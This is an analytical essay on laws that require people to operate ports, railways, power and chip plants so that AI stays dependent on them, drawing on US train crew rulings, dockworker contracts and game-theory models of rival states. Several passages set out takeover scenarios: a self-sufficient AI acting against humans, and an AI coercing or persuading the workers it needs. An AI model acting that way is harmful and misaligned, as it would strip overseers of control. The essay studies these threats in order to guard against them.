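# Can Rules Keeping Humans in Control of Critical Infrastructure Survive Competition?

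## Rules that keep people in control of critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the physical systems that the rest of an economy depends on, such as power stations and grids, ports, railways, water works and, more recently, data centres and the factories that make their chips. People still operate nearly all of it, though automation has reduced their numbers for decades. One proposal for guarding against a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) would legally bar the automation of certain essential functions. A port or a chip factory could otherwise use as much AI as its owner liked, but it would stop running without the people who perform those functions. If an AI system came to act against human interests, it would still depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, and people could refuse to provide them.

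A human chokepoint is a point in a physical system where operation stops unless a person acts. A human-operation mandate is a law that creates or preserves a chokepoint by requiring a person to be present at a given function, operate it or approve it. No state has adopted the full safeguard, which would impose such mandates across power, chips, transport and computing to keep AI dependent on people.

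The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in the comments under one of his articles in the newsletter Understanding AI that the right response to hostile AI is to avoid putting AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure. One reader suggested banning robots with human dexterity: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them." Another thought it would be enough for repair robots to take orders only from an on-site operator, who might run up to ten of them. The reply was that any such rule has to hold worldwide, against people who would gain by breaking it, and that an inspector can check a robot for human-level hands far more easily than for a wireless connection.

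### Self-sufficient AI

The safeguard stops working once AI no longer depends on people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines such AI in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. This would include mining high-purity quartz, turning it into wafers, etching the wafers into chips, constructing buildings and power stations, and finding substitutes as materials ran short.

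The definition depends on deployment as well as ability, and a mandate can change deployment. Cotra describes AI that could run the whole chain if people let it, in a world where humans have kept the building and maintenance of power plants for themselves. If those humans died, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed in time to keep the grid running, though she allows that it might find some creative way out. She doubts that humans would keep this work for themselves for long. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay adoption inside the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the capability exists. Part of her reason is that the industry is not highly regulated, which a mandate would change.

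In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of this within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Cotra suspects that the humanoid robots manufacturers already make by the thousand are held back more by weak software than by weak hardware. Lee points to their hands, which lack a human sense of touch, and to the cost of repair. He argues that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week cannot replace a human body that works for decades. Six years before the interview, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still are not. The two also disagree about tacit knowledge.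 Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that firms will have trained AI on much of that knowledge, because automating those workers is profitable, and that a general enough system could work out the rest by trial and error.

What a mandate would have to do depends on which forecast is right. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of a task and owners to hire a person for the remainder. If he is right, human chokepoints will persist for decades because nobody can afford to remove them, and a law would mostly require what owners would do anyway. If Cotra is right, the law would have to keep people in these roles even when a machine can do the same work for less, perhaps within ten years.

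Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the production chain and track the number as it falls. Construction gives a partial idea of the scale. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that each megawatt of new data-centre capacity takes about five person-years of labour and each megawatt of generation about six. A one-gigawatt site with matching new power supply would therefore take about 11,000 person-years. Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate of 500,000 new American jobs to build and power data centres, many of them for electricians who need four years of training. These figures measure the labour AI needs to grow, and the number of people who could halt a finished plant is probably far smaller.

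In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages of the transition. Removing every human from any major sector today would cut its output by 100%, because machines such as combine harvesters still need people to run them. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. A legally required human chokepoint keeps the loss from removing people at 100% even after the technology would have let it fall.

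These rules rest on the premise that an AI system would harm itself by getting rid of people it needs. AI Impacts, a research group, argues in a blog post that an AI that killed everyone at once would lose the power grid, its processors would wear out in five to seven years, and the engineers who knew how to make new ones would be dead. The AI could practise the missing skills beforehand, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more readily than they would detect deception. AI Impacts grants that the AI could persuade or coerce the workers instead, but argues that winning over every necessary worker around the world is much harder than winning over a chosen few. That argument weakens as the workforce shrinks. In the exchange between Cotra and Lee, Cotra warns that once thousands or hundreds of people suffice, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could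 matter a great deal. Lee can imagine workers with cameras and earpieces who do exactly what an AI tells them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. The AI would still need such workers, but they would control nothing. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, concludes from a bargaining model that AI's dependence on people gives them time to align AI with human interests but is no substitute for doing so.

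Keeping people at the controls also makes it easier to switch an AI system off, and this benefit does not depend on that premise. Once a bank or a grid relies on an AI system, switching it off does damage, and an organisation with the legal right to do so may have no workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that retained human expertise, independent fallback systems and tested transition procedures make interruption less harmful. For example, a port whose crews still know how to move containers can keep working if it shuts down its software for a day.

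### Four kinds of mandate

Mandates differ in what they require the person to do, and this determines whether a chokepoint exists at all. Suppose a port crane that moves containers between ship and quay can already find, lift and set down a container without human help.

A presence rule would require someone to be on the quay or in the cab whenever the crane moves. An inspector can check this easily, and in an accident there is somebody to press the emergency stop. But the crane keeps working if the person falls asleep or the port sends them home. Presence becomes a chokepoint only if engineers wire the crane to cut out when the cab is empty.

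The law could instead require a licensed crane driver to control the lifts. The port would then still have people able to work it by hand, each with a licence that could be revoked. (Whether a driver working remotely should count is a separate dispute.) But drivers need practice to build and keep that skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economic model of automation, describes a "Missing Junior Loop", in which automating routine work cuts off the supply of future experts because people become experts by doing that work. The model concerns cognitive work, but crane driving seems similar. If the rule let software make the ordinary lifts while the driver stood by, licensed drivers would eventually lack the skill to operate the cranes themselves.

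Under an approval rule, the crane proposes a lift but does not move until a person agrees. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which sorts AI in critical infrastructure by type of oversight, describes this person as a gatekeeper, whose approval the system needs before it can take a high-impact or safety-critical action. Under a veto rule, the crane goes ahead unless someone objects, so it would keep going if the workers walked out, whereas an approval rule would stop it. Frequent approvals also wear people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. A crane driver in that state would be a nominal operator, someone who satisfies the rule on paper but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change what the machine does.

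The most demanding mandate reserves for people a physical act that the machine cannot perform. For example, steel locks hold stacked containers together at the corners, and the law could require dockworkers to release them by hand and forbid the port to install equipment that can do it. The port could not then replace the dockworkers by changing the crane's software. The newsletter reader who wanted to ban dexterous robots was in effect proposing this for the whole economy. The protection lasts only until someone builds a machine that can release the locks, and it has a serious drawback, because the port can work only as fast as people can release them by hand.

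The steps an owner would have to take to remove the people also vary. Breakout time is the time a party needs to convert a human-operated facility into one that runs without people. If a port's crane can already work alone and the law requires only a person's presence or a click, breakout might take an afternoon. A port that has never owned a machine for unlocking containers would have to order, install and test one, and someone might notice.

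### The competitive objection

Suppose one port is required to keep people in control of its cranes, and a port across the bay is not. The second port's cranes run all night without crews, and it charges less per container, so shipping lines move their business there. The first port can follow its mandate fully and still lose traffic, then investment, and finally the political support that kept the mandate in place. The share of the world's containers under human control can shrink this way even if nobody breaks the law or wants to remove people.

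*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes this argument for whole economies. Firms that keep strict human oversight face a disadvantage that may drive them out of business, because AI labour takes only computing power to copy, works without fatigue, and avoids most of the taxes and regulations that apply to human workers. Some of the damage occurs before machines take over, because employers stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which makes automation more likely. States face the same choice, since one that relies on humans for defence or economic development may fall behind one that hands more of both to AI. Firms that profit from automation can also spend the proceeds on changing the rules.

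Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add in *Superintelligence Strategy* that ceding control to AI is hard to reverse. Each gain in efficiency quickens the pace, and keeping up requires still more AI. People lose the skills they need to take back control, and eventually halting the systems would cut off their own livelihoods. Armed forces are the least able to resist, since a modern force without AI would lose to one that had it. People give up authority through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without anyone ever choosing to surrender it.

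An owner who believes that removing people is dangerous still faces competitive pressure to do it. A port pays the full wages of its crane crews, while everyone shares whatever protection they provide. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly describes how firms capture the gains from automation and pass the risk of catastrophe on to others.

In Mohseni's model, competition can also take away the bargaining power that people were supposed to get from an AI's dependence on them. Leaving aside any harm that people could threaten, an AI that is indifferent to them and would keep a fraction θ of its full productivity without their help would give up at most a share 1 − θ of all resources to keep their cooperation. People can therefore end up better off than before AI only if 1 − θ is larger than the share they need to match their old position. Even complete dependence (θ = 0) gives no leverage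 to a group of suppliers that the AI can replace with an identical group, because the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. A hundred interchangeable ports under a hundred governments are in roughly that position. They would regain leverage by acting jointly, and a mandate covering all of them might achieve this if rival states could be relied on to comply.

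Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules could survive competition. They list compulsory human oversight among the possible remedies but expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap. The more value is lost to a restriction, the more firms gain by getting around it. If only some countries keep the restriction, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say.

All of this assumes that machines keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual-disempowerment accounts in general for this assumption, and if robotics stalled for a long time, many chokepoints would remain without any law. For anyone drafting a mandate, it is more useful to ask whether the required person slows the machine down. In the *Asterisk* interview, Lee asked why replacing thousands of workers at a chip factory would be hugely profitable if it saved their salaries but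 didn't make the factory run faster. The interviewer, Clara Collier, replied that trained workers are scarce enough to hold back expansion, and Cotra said that AI companies already strain the supply of chips. If Lee is right, a rule that only requires people to be present at a large power station would add wages the owner would barely notice, and it could last a long time. A rule that requires human approval or reserves manual work for people limits every operation to human speed, so it costs more as the machines get faster. Competition would then put the most pressure on the mandates that give people the most control.

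Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues measure how quickly a firm that keeps human operators loses to one that doesn't. The available evidence comes from human-operation rules in rail, shipping, road transport, aviation, nuclear power and ports, which governments made to prevent accidents or workers won to protect jobs. These rules show what firms do when they must pay for a person they would rather do without, but they are an imperfect guide to rules for AI. The machines could seldom do the whole job, so removing people would have saved less than it would in a fully automated port. A safety rule also loses its justification once the machine has fewer accidents than the crew. A rule meant to keep AI dependent on people would matter more as the machines improved, and its defenders would have to argue for it even when the machines had the better safety record.

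## How competition between firms wears down a domestic rule

### When a firm obeys

A port owner who could run cranes without crews will compare the wages saved with the likely cost of breaking the law. An owner who cares only about money will obey if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught in a given year, is at least as large as the yearly saving. The economist Gary Becker set out this way of thinking about law enforcement in 1968. If the saving is $10 million a year and the yearly chance of being caught is 20%, the penalty has to be at least $50 million. At those odds, the port will run for five years on average before an inspector catches it. By then it will have saved $50 million, so a smaller fine would leave it ahead.

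The required penalty grows quickly as the chance of detection falls. At 2% it is $500 million, more than many ports could pay, so a government that rarely catches violators would need some other threat, such as closing the port or prosecuting its managers. The condition also ignores owners who obey the rule because it is the law. There may be many of them, but a rule meant to hold for decades shouldn't depend on them.

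So far the saving includes only wages. A port that drops its crews before its rivals do can also cut its prices and take their traffic. If the extra traffic is worth $4 million a year, the gain from breaking the rule is $14 million and the penalty has to rise to $70 million.

The price cut also hurts the ports that obey. Suppose a port making $8 million a year matches the cut to keep its customers, which costs it $10 million in revenue. It now loses $2 million a year with its crews and would make $8 million without them. The wages it could save by breaking the rule haven't changed, so in theory a $50 million fine is still enough to deter it. But a company that expects to fail if it obeys has little left to lose. Its owners might break the rule and hope not to be caught, but they are more likely to spend their money on legal efforts to change it.

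This pressure mostly disappears if the government enforces the rule on every port in the market. Each port pays for crews and adds the cost to its prices, and no port loses traffic to another by complying. Ports that comply also have a reason to report one that doesn't. But customers may be able to switch to a foreign port or another kind of transport that the law doesn't cover, and companies that share a cost can lobby against it together.

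### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule can bind every competitor and still do harm if it targets the wrong company in a supply chain. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a product that passes through two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and its cost rises with the square of the amount.

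In the simplest version, the developer brings the product to safety level b₀, the specialist raises it to b₁, and revenue equals b₁. If they split the revenue evenly, the developer's profit is b₁/2 − b₀² and the specialist's is b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)². With no regulation, the developer stops at 0.25, because going further would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

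Now suppose the government requires a safety level of 0.49 in the finished product, which the product already exceeds, and requires nothing of the developer. The specialist must then reach 0.49 from wherever it starts or leave the market. Knowing this, the developer does no safety work. The specialist does all of it and stays in the market because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. With an even split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen one can reduce safety by nearly a quarter. Below 0.375, the requirement changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by doing no safety work.

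Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some requirement on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. Strong requirements on both companies work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company makes 0.25, more than it made with no rule. Both would have liked to agree to this extra effort, but without a law to bind them, neither could trust the other to deliver it. This may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

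The model assumes that everyone complies, so it does not cover cheating, but it helps show whom a human-operation mandate should bind. A crane manufacturer and the port that buys the crane are in a similar position to the developer and the specialist. If the law only requires the port to keep somebody in the cab, the manufacturer can leave out the manual controls, and the port can comply with a person who has nothing to operate. Also requiring working manual controls on every crane would prevent this. However, a weak rule can only displace effort that companies were already making. Customers in the model pay for safety, whereas few shipping lines would pay extra for a crane with a driver. Where owners already want to remove people, a weak mandate is therefore more likely to be useless than harmful.

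### The two-person train crew

American freight railroads have spent a decade fighting a rule about how many people must be on a train. Crews had shrunk from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. No federal regulation set a minimum. In July 2013, a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and its cargo of crude oil exploded, killing 47 people.

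The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety. The committee's working group could not agree. In March 2016 the agency proposed a two-person minimum anyway, with some exceptions, while admitting it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

In May 2019, under a new administration, the agency withdrew the proposal. It said that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe, and that a staffing rule would get in the way of automation. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports that the agency's head, Ron Batory, cited a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman that the railroads' trade association had commissioned. The agency also declared that its decision overrode any state law setting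 a minimum crew size, which would have left the railroads free of crew rules everywhere in the country.

California, Washington and Nevada, which had sought their own laws requiring two-person crews, sued. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* reported in 2021 that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had thrown out the withdrawal because the agency went from proposing a minimum of two people to permitting one-person crews nationwide without letting the public comment on the change. The Association of American Railroads complained that the government was promoting automation on the highways while holding the railroads to "20th century staffing rules".

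The agency tried again in 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour, and issued a final rule in April 2024. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) makes two crew members the default but allows several exceptions. A small or regional railroad that had run one-person trains for at least two years may continue if it notifies the agency, adopts certain safety procedures and installs alerters, which stop a train if the engineer stops responding. It may also start new one-person services this way if the trains do not carry specified types or amounts of hazardous materials.

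The largest railroads, called Class I, need the agency's approval to run a train with one person, and smaller railroads need it to start hauling the specified hazardous materials that way. The applicant submits a risk assessment, the public has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days. To approve, it must find the operation "as safe or safer" than one with two people. This approval is in effect a waiver, and railroads have begun to ask for one-person waivers. First Coast Railroad, a short line in Florida and Georgia, asked for one in 2026.

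The final rule was softer than the 2022 proposal. The Federal Railroad Administration dropped a flat ban on one-person crews for the most dangerous cargo. It also dropped a requirement that railroads get special approval for automated trains, reasoning that any such train that did not comply with other safety rules would need permission under those rules. But the agency says its regulations do not explicitly require a human operator, since their drafters assumed there would be one.

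The railroad dispute leaves a serious gap in the evidence about AI control, because it has only been about keeping a second person on the train. The engineer does nearly all the work at the controls, so a train without a conductor still depends on a person to drive it. Nobody has yet tested how hard American railroads would fight to remove the engineer too, but they would presumably save more by doing so.

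### The missing evidence

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule in court, arguing mainly that the agency had no data suggesting that one-person crews are less safe than two-person crews. The agency had more or less said so itself in 2016 and 2019. In August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled against the challengers by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

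The majority answered that the law does not require such data. Congress told the agency to make safety rules "as necessary", which the judges read as letting it decide what to regulate and when. Quoting an earlier case, the court said that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee." Major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and an agency that needed statistical proof could not act until crashes had happened.

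The agency did have other kinds of evidence. Some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Research on the mental demands of the job raised concerns about leaving one person to do it. Automatic braking systems still had outages, and only a second crew member could do certain jobs, such as securing a stopped train with hand brakes. Railroad workers also described close calls. One former engineer recalled a small child on the track who did not respond to the horn or bell, but did respond to a visual warning from the conductor, who had run out onto the nose of the engine. The majority added that the railroads had produced no evidence that crew size makes no difference.

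Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, arguing that the research was largely the same as what the agency had found inadequate in 2019. She wrote that the agency had not connected the rise in human error to crew size, and that its evidence on longer trains came from a study covering 2008 to 2017. The agency could not name one accident caused by having one person on board instead of two. Even at Lac-Mégantic, Canadian investigators had been unable to conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the disaster.

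Branch seems to be right on the narrow factual question, since nobody has measured the safety benefit of the second person. The majority could uphold the rule anyway because it was deciding who should bear the uncertainty. A mandate meant to prevent loss of control over AI would need even more deference of this kind, because its defenders could not cite accident trends for something that has never happened. The train ruling also rests on a statute that requires the agency to put safety first, and a law about AI dependence would need a similar requirement.

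The railroads also pointed to Europe, where freight trains commonly run with one person. The agency replied that European freight trains are much shorter, averaging about 40 cars, and that European regulators attach conditions to one-person operation, including the equivalent of an alerter.

### What the second person costs

The agency estimated that its rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. That figure covers alerters, risk assessments and other paperwork, but not wages for second crew members. The agency reasoned that the Class I railroads already ran two-person trains, and that any railroad could apply to switch. Branch called it absurd to require more labour and refuse to count its cost. She noted that the agency's lawyers had conceded in oral argument that they expected two people to remain the norm.

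If the agency approves most applications, the rule costs little but doesn't keep many people on trains, but if it approves few, wages are the main cost. The majority found the railroads' claim that approval would be virtually impossible to be speculation, and it may have been, since the process was new. But the estimate leaves out S in the compliance condition, and without that figure outsiders can't tell how much pressure the rule is under.

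Union Pacific, one of the largest railroads, wants to take conductors off trains and station workers it calls "expeditors" on the ground, each helping several trains in an area. According to Union Pacific, a conductor mostly prepares trains for departure and occasionally deals with small mechanical problems. The Federal Railroad Administration objected that this description leaves out the conductor's role in catching the engineer's mistakes. Union Pacific also argued that expeditors would be less tired because they would start each day from a home terminal, but it did not offer regular shifts to the engineer, who would be alone on the train.

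The railroads' strongest commercial argument was that a rule can treat every railroad alike and still put all of them at a disadvantage against trucking companies that are free to automate. Research commissioned by the railroads' association suggested that convoys of partly automated trucks could cut trucking costs by around 29% and shift tens of millions of tons of freight from rail to road. The agency called the technology unproven and said its rule cost too little to cause such a shift, but that reply relies on the same cost estimate that leaves out wages. If automated trucking becomes cheap, the railroads will make the argument again with better numbers. The argument also applies to any mandate that covers one industry but not its substitutes.

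The railroads have also sought repeal in Congress. Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025) describes the Train Crew Choice Act, which Representative Eric Burlison introduced in September 2025 to repeal the rule and let freight railroads decide when a train needs two people. Burlison's earlier bill failed in the previous Congress. After the court decision in August 2026, the two trade associations said they were considering their options.

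### Unions as enforcers

A union can enforce a staffing rule without waiting for an inspector. Its members are on site, so they notice at once when a machine takes over somebody's job, and they can strike. In the compliance condition, this means the chance of detection is close to 100% and the penalty is a shutdown of the business.

An agreement that the firemen's union won in 1937 kept firemen on most diesel locomotives for about a quarter of a century. On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire that heated the boiler. Diesels have no such fire, but the union won the agreement partly on the ground that a second person could keep a lookout and take over if the engineer collapsed. By 1959 the railroads were demanding an end to the agreement. In August 1963, when a national rail strike looked certain, Congress blocked the strike and sent the dispute to a board for binding arbitration,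 the first time it had done this in peacetime.

In November the board allowed the railroads to eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, with protections for the men who had served longest. Local union officials could choose which of the remaining jobs to keep. A few state laws outlasted the national agreement. Arkansas still required firemen on many trains, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that the federal arbitration had not overridden its laws. In 1968 the Court upheld those laws again, rejecting a claim that they unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. In 1972 the railroads and the union agreed to phase out most of the remaining firemen. The Arkansas laws gave railroads good reason to want the 2019 withdrawal to override state laws too.

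The firemen lost their protection because their strike threat was so strong. A national rail strike would have hurt the whole economy, so Congress took away the union's right to strike, which left it with no way to punish the railroads. Other unions in critical infrastructure could face the same response. A government might repeal a human-operation mandate within a week to restore power during a strike, even if it would never do so in normal times.

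Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have so far kept their protection. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, negotiates one master contract for container ports from Maine to Texas. In June 2024 it broke off talks with the employers after finding that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without union labour. In October its members struck for three days. The two sides reached an agreement on automation in January 2025, and their contract runs until the end of September 2030.

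The 2018 contract prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, and defined "fully automated" as machinery "devoid of human interaction". The current contract keeps the prohibition. Employers can introduce equipment that automates part of the work, but they have to deal with the union over jobs and staffing. The definition is very narrow if read literally, because a crane that waits for one click from a person in an office is not devoid of human interaction, even if that person clicks for ten cranes. Most of the practical protection therefore comes from the union's say over staffing.

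Because the contract covers the whole coast, Savannah can't undercut New York by getting rid of its crane drivers. But West Coast dockworkers have a separate union, whose contracts have allowed employers to automate since 2008. Cargo from Asia bound for the middle of the country can often go by either coast, so some competition remains.

Unions defend their members' livelihoods, which overlaps with keeping people in control but isn't the same goal. A union might agree to phase out jobs gradually in exchange for generous payments, and its members could be quite satisfied. But that deal would defeat a mandate meant to keep AI dependent on people. A government that relied on unions to enforce such a mandate would need to prevent them from agreeing to give up the jobs.

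### Which firms press first

Small railroads were the first to run trains with one-person crews. Indiana Rail Road, a regional company, began doing so in 1997. Wages are a heavy burden on a small line with little traffic, and its operations are simple enough to make a one-person crew plausible. Regulators found these companies easy to accommodate, and the 2024 rule lets them continue after giving notice.

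The Class I railroads then cited Indiana Rail Road, a small operator, as a model for their own plans. The Federal Railroad Administration answered that the company had described hauling a single commodity, with no hazardous materials, on a network far simpler than theirs. The comparison will be harder to dismiss as more one-person trains build up a record. Railroads that get special approval must report their safety data every year, which will supply some of the evidence that has been missing since 2016. If those trains prove as safe as two-person trains, the largest railroads will have the case they lacked in court. An exemption for small operators can therefore weaken a mandate for operators it doesn't cover, and if a rule for ports or power stations included one, large companies would probably seek the same treatment.

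The train crew rule survived its first decade because different institutions defended it at different times. States sued when the federal agency gave up on the rule, the agency took it up again after an election, and judges then deferred to the agency. That deference could also protect a future decision to repeal the rule, provided the agency follows the proper procedure and explains its decision. The Arkansas laws lasted because the state government defended them after the union had lost. Only the union defends the dockworkers' ban, and it will have to win the ban again in 2030.

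## When rival states keep a shared limit, and which leave first

No authority can fine the United States or China the way a government can fine a port that breaks a staffing rule. If the two countries agreed to keep people in control of their ports, power stations and chip plants, the main penalty for cheating would be the other country's response, which could be to automate too or cut off trade. Each country would therefore weigh keeping the agreement against defecting, which means breaking or leaving it, openly or in secret, while the other complies. Its choice would depend mostly on how much power it would gain by automating and how much it fears the danger that automation creates for everyone.

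### Two versions of the game

Suppose two countries of similar size each choose whether to keep people in these roles or to automate. A country that automates alone gains 4 units of wealth and military strength, and its rival loses 4. If both automate, the gains and losses cancel out. Automation also creates a risk that people lose control of AI, and both countries bear that risk in full. The first country to automate creates most of the risk, because an AI that can sustain itself in one country no longer needs the people in the other. The second country adds only 1 unit of risk.

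The table shows one country's result compared with its result when both keep the agreement. The first country to automate creates a danger worth 1 unit in the middle column and 6 units in the right-hand column.

| | Small danger (1) | Large danger (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep people in control | 0 | 0 |
| This country automates alone | 3 | −2 |
| Both automate | −2 | −7 |
| Only the rival automates | −5 | −10 |

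If the danger is small, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by automating, whether the other automates (−2 instead of −5) or not (3 instead of 0). They both end up at −2, although both would prefer 0.

The larger danger turns the game into a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. A country that automated alone would now lose 2, so it prefers to keep humans in control as long as its rival does the same. But it will still automate if it expects its rival to, because losing 7 is better than losing 10. With these numbers, complying is the better choice only if the country is more than 60% sure that its rival will comply.

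A country whose rival keeps humans in control will do the same if the danger it would create by automating outweighs the power it would gain. If the rival automates, the country will follow if the power it would otherwise lose outweighs the danger it would add. The limit holds only if both governments take the danger seriously. If only one does, the other will automate, and the worried government will probably follow.

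Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same divide in a model of two companies developing a technology that could end in disaster for both. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each company keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. They quote two executives who seem to see themselves in the high-risk case. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

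### Catching a cheat in time

The analysis so far assumes that each country chooses only once. In practice governments choose again every month, and a government that cheats today can expect its rival to stop complying later. This can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when the threat of a permanent race is enough to sustain restraint. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. At high risk, endless racing by both companies is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Until risk reaches that level,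 the companies can sustain restraint by agreeing that if either speeds up, both will race forever, as long as each prefers permanent restraint to permanent racing.

The response also has to come in time. Secret defection is not worthwhile if other states can detect it and respond before the cheater turns its head start into a lasting advantage.

Suppose a country secretly starts converting its ports and chip plants to run without people. The conversion takes 6 months, and the country then needs 12 months of unstaffed operation to build a lead that its rival can't close. The rival therefore has 18 months to notice and respond. If it notices after 8 months and takes 6 to respond, it acts in month 14 and the cheater loses its lead. If it notices after 13 months, it acts in month 19, which is too late.

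The 6 months of conversion are the breakout time, and they matter as much as the inspections do. Without them the rival has only 12 months, so a response in month 14, which would otherwise be well in time, comes too late. The test also leaves out whatever the cheater earns before anyone responds, so a government that needs money quickly might cheat even when its rival can respond in time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each company can hide its progress for a fixed number of months. A company that races in secret gains a lead equal to that delay multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full-speed development. If safety moves at half speed and the delay is 8 months, the company gains a lead worth 4 months of full-speed work, which it keeps even if its rival then races. At intermediate risk, restraint may therefore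 survive only if the delay is below some threshold. If the risk is low enough, the companies race however short the delay, and if it is high enough, restraint can survive any delay.

Faster detection can make an agreement harder to start. *Racing to Ruin* models companies that can each stop only once and don't know whether their rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can lead each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. The problem disappears once detection is fast enough. States might avoid it by agreeing on a common start date for their treaty and having inspectors in place by then.

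### How long an agreement can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this kind of timing test to a pause in advanced AI development by two countries. The leader is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and ideas it picks up from the leader, which at first account for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to pick up as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. These figures are unmeasured and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from Gan's own assumptions.

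A leader that pauses alone can therefore stay ahead for a year, but by the end its rival has caught up and the leader has no time left to respond to anything. A leader that only slows down will also eventually fall behind if it moves more slowly than the follower's own research, unless it finishes first. Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that among companies, too, restraint by one achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

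In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%, so an agreement adds little in the first year. Its value is that it lets both countries pause for longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. These figures apply only if the danger ends as soon as one country completes its development. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

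Gan tests whether the countries would keep such an agreement by giving each a payoff of 3.2 for cheating successfully, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the countries need inspections, and each pays for them. A cheater caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Compared with mutual restraint, it risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. That chance may not reassure its rival, because about two in three attempts would still succeed.

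Reaching 32% costs more when inspectors have less time. They must be able to find a secret programme at a rate of about 0.383/w per month, where w is the number of months before a cheater catches up. At Gan's assumed cost of inspections, neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056 per month, because beyond that the agreement costs more than it is worth. The required rate reaches that limit when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a cheater can catch up faster than that, the countries can't sustain the agreement.

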